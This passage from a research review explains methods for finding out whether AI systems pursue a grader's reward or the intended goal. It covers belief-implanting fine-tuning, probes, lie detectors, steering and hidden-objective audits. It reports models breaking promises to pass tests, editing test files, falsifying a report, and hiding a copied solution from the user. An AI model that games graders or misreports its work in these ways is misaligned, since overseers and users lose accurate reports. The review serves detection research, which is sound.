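Take one of the two styles, such as comprehensions. Let $p$ be the share of answers in that style from the copy that believes the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the alternative. Let $q$ be the share from the copy that believes the reverse. The *log-odds gap* is

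$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;-\; \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The model follows the grader if the gap is positive and the other authority if it is negative. A gap near zero is consistent with habit, but it can also mean that the model gives both authorities equal weight or didn't recall the documents while coding.

Log-odds make styles with different starting rates easier to compare. If a model already uses a style 90% of the time, its rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. A change from 90% to 99% gives a log-odds gap of 2.4, slightly more than the 2.2 from 50% to 90%. Because a rate of 0% or 100% would make the log-odds infinite, the researchers estimate each rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ of the $n$ answers use the style.

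### Trying the method on models with a known target

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make the training data, they gave the model tasks in which these three authorities had conflicting preferences, told it which one to please and kept the runs in which it complied. They then had it rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own goal. In new tasks of the same kind, each version took the action its authority preferred in 67% to 72% of runs.

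The method correctly identified which authority each of the three versions followed on short Python problems. For example, the grader-pleasing version used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and the users preferred loops than when the preferences were reversed.

It did less well with the user-pleasing version, whose average gap slightly favoured the grader over the users on the other three sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the version itself, which had learned its target least thoroughly. The original gpt-oss-120b leaned towards the grader on all four sets of tasks, and training moved it towards the users on every one. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the sign of a single gap.

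### Results for o3 and for reward hackers

The main experiment used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding styles and two directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

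Averaged over all tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps between other authorities changed much less. The growth was clear on the short Python problems but uneven elsewhere. For example, on coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between the grader and the users had moved in the grader's favour was only 17%.

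Since coding style is trivial, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the agent could finish only by using a particular editing tool, but to get the access rights it needed, it had to promise its supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who demanded honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the fine-tuned copies broke the promise, in about 300 runs each.

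| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late checkpoint had been following the leadership, the percentages would have differed in the opposite direction. Both would have been low if its only aim had been honesty, and high if its only aim had been to finish the task. In a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, the late checkpoint also showed a much larger difference than the early one.

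Before fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after training on documents describing a grader that rewarded completion, so those documents did not teach it to break promises. Most of the difference between the two copies came from the documents describing a grader that rewarded honesty, which largely stopped the promise-breaking. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint, perhaps because any text about honesty makes a model attend to it more. This is one reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original.

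The method can also help distinguish a habit of hacking from reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, rewarding it for passing tests, and it had learned to edit the test files. On the short Python problems, the original model used comprehensions 33 percentage points more often when the grader favoured them, averaged over the three opposing authorities. The difference was 86 points for the reward-hacking version.

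A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't have affected this choice, because the documents said nothing about editing tests. The training seems to have made the model more responsive to the grader in general. A second reward hacker, based on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller increase, from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research already had the impression that this model had learned to seek reward less strongly.

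### How far to trust the implanted beliefs

A later checkpoint might show a larger gap only because it makes better use of the documents. The late o3 checkpoint did mention their contents more often in its reasoning, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly. The grader's advantage over each of the other authorities still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. However, this analysis discarded nearly all of the early checkpoint's answers, keeping at most 1.1% of them on the ten sets of tasks that the researchers had added to their original four.

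A more serious problem is that the o3 checkpoints almost never mentioned anyone but the grader when reasoning about the documents. A model that recalls only that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, so belief transfer could again explain its behaviour. When asked directly, the checkpoints usually also knew the other authority's preference, but they may not have thought of it while coding.

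The honesty results are harder to explain this way, because the model would have to infer that OpenAI's leadership wants it to deceive a supervisor. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It still broke its promise, after noting that the tests would otherwise fail. The researchers picked this run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such reasoning was.

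What a model recalls may depend on what it pursues. The version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership almost always recalled the leadership's preference, but in one case it recalled the opposing preference of European Union law only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it on the same documents about the law but not the opposing ones, it recalled the law's preference every time.

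Models may also hold implanted beliefs too weakly for the beliefs to change much else. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to let the model learn to hack without becoming badly behaved in other ways, but they did not prevent that wider effect. Højmark and colleagues left out the ordinary text that *Shallow Beliefs* mixed in, and also left out a marker at the start of each document, because both make models less likely to bring up the new facts. Their models still often failed to recall the documents in more complex tasks.

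Fine-tuning can also have side effects, and the conclusions are about the original model, not the fine-tuned one. The researchers did not broadly compare the two models on unrelated tasks. Most of their results come from a single fine-tuned copy per setting. When they repeated one setting five times with an earlier recipe, the final rates all fell between 82% and 86%, but any two of the five document sets shared more than 80% of their documents.

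The results come from one training run and apply to the tasks in the study, which were mostly short programming problems. The checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The results are evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader, but not that the released o3 would break its promises at these rates.

### When the model recognises the test

It would take much less work to tell the model in the prompt that the grader favours one style and the users prefer another. But people rarely write such things in real tasks, so a capable model may infer that it is being tested. If it then sides with the users, its objective may be to help them, or it may be to satisfy an evaluator the prompt doesn't mention, namely whoever set the test, whom it expects to approve of helping users.

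Højmark and colleagues found that stating the conflict in the prompt could detect a preference for the grader in the o3 checkpoints but couldn't show how that preference changed. The gap did not grow between the early and late checkpoints, and it shrank in many comparisons, although the fine-tuning method showed clear growth. The late checkpoint may have been responding to signs of a test. It was also generally less responsive to instructions in prompts, which would shrink the gap.

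Implanted beliefs avoid this clue because the prompt contains only an ordinary task. The researchers used language models to search about 80,000 answers for suspicion that someone had planted the information, then reviewed the most likely cases by hand. They found one run in which a model's answer raised the possibility that the grader's preference was a distraction. This kind of search can find only suspicion that appears in the answers, and more capable models may be better at detecting that someone has altered their beliefs.

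### From tested cases to untested ones

A conflict test covers a limited set of cases, but developers also want to know what the system will do in others. Bellot and colleagues calculate how much an observer can infer about its behaviour in those cases, assuming that the observer knows what the system is trying to achieve, that the system has correctly learned the effects of its actions in the observed environment, and that it chooses the action it expects to work best.

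Their main example is an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. Suppose 40% of the observed patients have a certain blood pressure. Among them, A helps half and B helps everyone. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that level. Which treatment will the system choose?

The record doesn't determine which treatment the system expects to help more patients. For the 40% who would have had that blood pressure anyway, the results should be the same as before. Nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60% once the drug changes their blood pressure, so the system could believe that either treatment would help all of them or none. If it believes A would help all of them and B none, it expects A to help 80% of patients and B to help 40%. If it believes the reverse, it expects A to help 20% and B to help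 everyone. Both beliefs fit everything the system did and saw in the observed environment.

Write $z$ for the blood pressure that the drug produces, $P_d(z)$ for the share of observed patients who had it under treatment $d$, and $P_d(z, Y{=}1)$ for the share who had it and got better. The observer can rule out a treatment $d^*$ if some other treatment $d$ is better even when the unseen patients all favour $d^*$:

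$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) \;>\; P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}1) + 1 - P_{d^*}(z)$$

In the example, the left side for B is 0.4 and the right side for A is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so A remains possible. If 90% of the observed patients had that blood pressure and the success rates were the same, the left side would be 0.9 and the right side 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. With these success rates, the observer can be sure of this whenever the share of patients with that blood pressure exceeds two thirds.

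The inequality is the simplest case of Bellot and colleagues' first theorem. The theorem also shows that no other analysis of the same record could rule out more choices. If the inequality fails for every alternative, some set of beliefs that fits the record makes $d^*$ the system's best choice. Records from several environments can narrow the range of possible beliefs. But if the system learns only that something has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any choice.

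The limits are looser if the system pursues a proxy. Suppose that at least 90% of patients who get better also count as successes by the system's own measure. Without a proxy, the observer knows that B's expected advantage over A is at least −0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the proxy, this lower bound falls to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

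The same reasoning applies to a coding agent if a faulty test suite replaces the blood pressure. If none of the recorded tasks had a faulty suite, $P_d(z)$ is 0 and the inequality can't hold for any pair of patches, even after 10,000 ordinary bugs. An observer can narrow the possibilities by assuming more about causes. A mistake in the tests doesn't change whether a patch works for the user, so an agent that understands this and wants a working program will choose as it did before. But the observer would first have to know that the agent wants a working program, which can't be learned from how it handles ordinary bugs.

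## Evidence from inside the system

On the mechanistic account of objectives, an agent has the intended controller if its estimate of whether a patch will work causes its choice. If researchers could find and change that estimate inside the network, they might be able to identify the controller even on an ordinary bug.

Researchers have two main tools, probes and interventions. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and predicts some variable from them, such as whether a patch works. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations partway through a run to see whether the action changes too. One kind of intervention, *activation patching*, copies activations from one run into another. Another, *steering*, adds or subtracts a fixed list of numbers called a vector, often the difference between the network's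 activations on two kinds of input.

### What a probe reads

Suppose the activations contain three numbers for each patch. The number $w$ is 1 if the network expects the patch to work and 0 if it doesn't. In the same way, $p$ records whether it expects the patch to pass the tests, and $k$ whether the patch looks familiar. A simple probe computes a weighted sum,

$$\text{reading} = \alpha w + \beta p + \kappa k,$$

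and developers adjust the weights until the reading is 1 for working patches and 0 for the rest.

If the developers use only ordinary bugs, $w$, $p$ and $k$ are always equal, and any weights that add up to 1 give a perfect score. They might then label the probe "working patch" even if $\beta$ is 1 and the other weights are 0, in which case it reads only whether the patch will pass.

Conflict cases would reveal the mistake. With a faulty test suite, the working patch has $w=1$, $p=0$ and $k=1$, so the reading is correct only if $\alpha+\kappa=1$, which makes $\beta$ zero. With an unusual bug, the working patch has $w=1$, $p=1$ and $k=0$, so a correct reading also requires $\kappa$ to be zero. A reading that is correct in both cases therefore depends only on $w$. This test works only if the network judges these patches correctly and the labels come from someone who has checked the patches,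 not from the test suite.

Real networks have thousands of activations at each layer, and nobody has a complete list of the variables a probe might pick up. Research on lie detection shows the problems this causes. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods for reading a language model's beliefs from its activations. One, by Azaria and Mitchell, trains a classifier on statements labelled true or false. The other, by Burns and colleagues, uses no labels and looks for something in the activations that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Both failed to generalise in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on affirmative statements didn't generalise to negated ones.

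Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. The patch example suggests one such reason. Most true statements in a training set are also statements that most people would accept, so a high score doesn't show whether the probe detects truth or general acceptance.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions the result about negation and proposes that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. But its test for success is lenient, since a probe passes if it ranks a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time.

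Newer detectors have a similar weakness. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four on lies induced by a prompt, and all four did better on more capable models. Cooney then tried them on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The three that relied on activations or word probabilities did much worse. The fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. But Cooney had used written reasoning to verify what the models believed, which favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

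Even a perfect detector of false statements could miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. A coding agent does the same if it reports that all tests pass when it knows the tests are weak and the patch is broken.

### Representing a variable and acting on it

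A probe that accurately reads a network's estimate of whether a patch will work still doesn't identify the controller, because all three kinds might contain that estimate. An evaluator-tracking controller may use it to predict whether the patch will pass a good test suite. A cue-driven controller in a large language model may contain it because the model learned about software from text, even if the estimate plays no part in choosing the patch.

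We can write the score that the network gives a patch as

$$\text{score} = a\,w + b\,p + c\,k.$$

In the pure cases, only $a$ is above zero for the intended controller, only $b$ for the proxy-tracking controller, and only $c$ for the cached one. We can measure $w$ perfectly with a probe and still learn nothing about $a$. But if an intervention raises $w$ by 1 and leaves $p$ and $k$ unchanged, the score rises by $a$.

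In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Alex Turner and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

In one layer of the network, Turner and colleagues found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the picture of the maze. By increasing a single number in one of these channels, they could often send the mouse to the matching place in the maze, although the cheese in the picture had not moved. When they subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, the mouse behaved much as if there were no cheese.

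The edit showed that the cheese representation influenced the route, which a probe alone couldn't have established. But a network would have followed the edit whether it pursued cheese, pursued the reward for reaching cheese, or simply moved towards wherever these channels were most active. The edit also gave only partial control over the route, and the network's tendency to head for the corner shows that cheese was not its only target.

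### Maps and useless keys in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests, probes and interventions. They told the language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a maze drawn as text, one move at a time. It attempted 300 mazes, ten times each. Its moves got worse as the mazes became larger and more densely walled, but reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore wasn't relying on responses tied to particular layouts.

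Keys did affect the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Some wrong moves would go that way by chance, so the 75% figure overstates the key's influence. In mazes with two equally short paths, the model took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in matching mazes without a key.

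Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a cue from earlier training competed with the goal in the prompt, and a single label for the controller would leave out part of what determined the moves.

They then trained probes to predict what was in each square. On 11-by-11 mazes, a probe that was itself a small neural network was right about 76% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The better probe usually placed the model's position and the goal within two squares of the truth, but it often missed walls. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probe decoded. This could mean the model was pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. But an inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance, and overall about 87% of the model's moves were right in the real maze,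 against 82.5% in the decoded one. The researchers suggest the decoded maze matched less well because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the model and one for the goal.

Other probes predicted the model's moves. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time just before the model began its written reasoning and 66.5% of the time just after the reasoning ended, compared with 25% for guessing. A powerful probe could in principle solve the maze itself, so the researchers compared probes of different sizes. Larger ones didn't consistently do better, which suggests that much of the information came from the model.

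The interventions were less successful. The researchers copied in activations from runs where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations at every layer, either at the maze text or immediately before the move. Replacing every layer's activations at the maze text is close to showing the model a different maze, so it doesn't isolate an internal map or goal. Replacing the activations at a single layer, at the kind of text position where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The model may keep copies of the information elsewhere, or the part the probes read may not drive its moves.

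### What models represent about their graders

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 4.8 describes a search for representations of graders inside the model. The researchers recorded activations at 50 random points in each of tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes, and a second model translated the activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. A classifier then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader.

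In around 5% of the episodes, the method found signs of such reasoning even though the prompt didn't mention grading and Claude never wrote about it. In 0.5% of all sampled episodes, including those where the prompt did mention grading, the classifier flagged Claude as adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The 5% could be too low because the search sampled few points in each episode. It is also an average over training, so it may not describe the released model.

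These figures are evidence that Claude represented a grader, but not that the grader guided its actions, because an intended controller may also notice that someone will grade its work. The written descriptions don't fully resolve this, even when they seem to state a motive.

In one coding episode described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the model found the finished solution in the project's history and used it, but didn't mention this in its report to the user. The translated activations described a need for the reasoning to look like good engineering practice rather than like matching the grader. But Anthropic warns that the translator can invent things, and that a description on its own shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is acting on that idea.

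For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same parameters, Anthropic then ran an intervention using another version of the model, which may behave differently from the released one. Signs of grader awareness were more common in coding tasks that Anthropic considered at high risk of grader exploitation, and they increased in those tasks during training.

To steer against this awareness, the researchers compared the model's activations on the sentence "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activations on versions that added that the work would be graded or that the assistant was exploiting its judge. They made three vectors in this way and used them to suppress the representation while the model worked on a sample of the high-risk tasks. They then measured three habits in how it presented its work:

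- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls,
- advertising its own good conduct,
- declaring that it was following the user's instructions.

All three became less common, and the reward for the model's behaviour fell. The researchers chose a steering strength that barely affected output quality, so general confusion is unlikely to explain the results. The changes were mainly in presentation rather than in how the model solved the problems, although the researchers didn't measure other effects.

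This is causal evidence that a representation related to grading increased some rewarded habits. It doesn't show that the model chose those habits because it predicted a reward. The representation might be a cue that triggers a stored style of writing when the model recognises a graded task. Suppressing the representation would then reduce the habits in a cached controller as well as in a proxy-tracking one. A tester could distinguish the two by changing what the model believes the grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with contrastive fine-tuning, and then checking whether the same representation promotes different habits.

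When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly, so other features of the tasks also mattered. The researchers did not test whether strengthening the representation would make the model exploit its graders more, though they suggest that experiment.

### Auditing a planted objective

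Researchers can't check claims about most models' overall objectives because they don't know the true ones. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by training a language model to have an objective they had chosen. They first trained it on documents that described 52 invented biases of *reward models*, the models that score answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these biases. It also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than a stored response for each bias.

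Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three had access to its parameters and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not uncover it.

The successful teams talked to the model, searched its training data and used *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. Because these teams had the training data as well as the parameters, their success doesn't show how much the internal evidence contributed. The data included documents about the biases that the model exploited, and there might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident. Sparse autoencoders also failed to give Anthropic a measure of grader awareness in its work on Mythos 5.

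### Combining conflict cases with interventions

Suppose an agent would normally submit the familiar patch for an ordinary bug, but a tester lowers one of the agent's internal estimates for that patch below the same estimate for the rival patch. The pure controllers should then respond as follows.

| Estimate lowered for the familiar patch | Intended controller | Proxy-tracking controller | Cached controller |
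|---|---|---|---|
| It will work | rival patch | familiar patch | familiar patch |
| It will pass | familiar patch | rival patch | familiar patch |
| It looks familiar | familiar patch | familiar patch | rival patch |
| All three | rival patch | rival patch | rival patch |

A tester can distinguish the three controllers by lowering the system's internal estimate that "it will work" in one run and that "it will pass" in another. The task contains no conflict between working and passing, so nothing in the prompt suggests a test. A tester who can only vary the task can't do this.

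However, the tester needs a vector that changes only one estimate. Subtracting the activations for bad patches from those for good ones doesn't produce such a vector if the patches come from ordinary bugs. The resulting vector changes all three estimates together, so every controller switches to the rival patch. To separate the estimates, the tester needs cases where they conflict, such as two equally familiar patches that both pass a weak test suite when only one of them works.

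The estimates may also affect each other, since a proxy-tracking controller might base its estimate that a patch will pass on its estimate that the patch will work. Lowering the "will work" estimate would then lower the "will pass" estimate too, and the agent would switch patches just as an intended controller does. The tester can try to hold the "will pass" estimate fixed, or can intervene on a bug whose test suite is faulty and where the agent's estimates already reflect that a working patch is no longer likely to pass. In that case, lowering the "will work" estimate should still affect an intended controller's choice of patch but not a proxy-tracking controller's.

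The strongest design therefore builds the vectors from conflict cases, checks their effects on different conflict cases, and then applies them to ordinary bugs. Rival explanations are much less plausible if an agent chooses the working patch in conflict cases and switches when researchers lower "it will work" but not when they lower "it will pass". Both kinds of evidence are needed because an agent that suspects a test and wants to look good could also choose the working patch, and a vector might change something other than what its label suggests.

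Interventions can also target a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested in an earlier version of Opus 4.8 across 200 simulated scenarios, and misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Steering with unrelated vectors, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving, usually had a smaller effect in the same direction. The steering also made the model's output worse, which complicates the comparison. A tester should therefore compare each vector with unrelated ones of the same strength and check that the agent can still write a good patch.

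If the choice doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret. The network may store the same estimate in several places, as the grid-world model may have done with its map, so changing one copy might have no effect even if the choice depends on the estimate.

A clear result also identifies only the estimate that directly drives the choice. A schemer that seeks approval to gain power later and a system that wants approval for its own sake would both switch patches if their estimate that the current patch will pass fell. To tell them apart, the tester would have to change what the system expects approval to lead to and see whether it still seeks approval.
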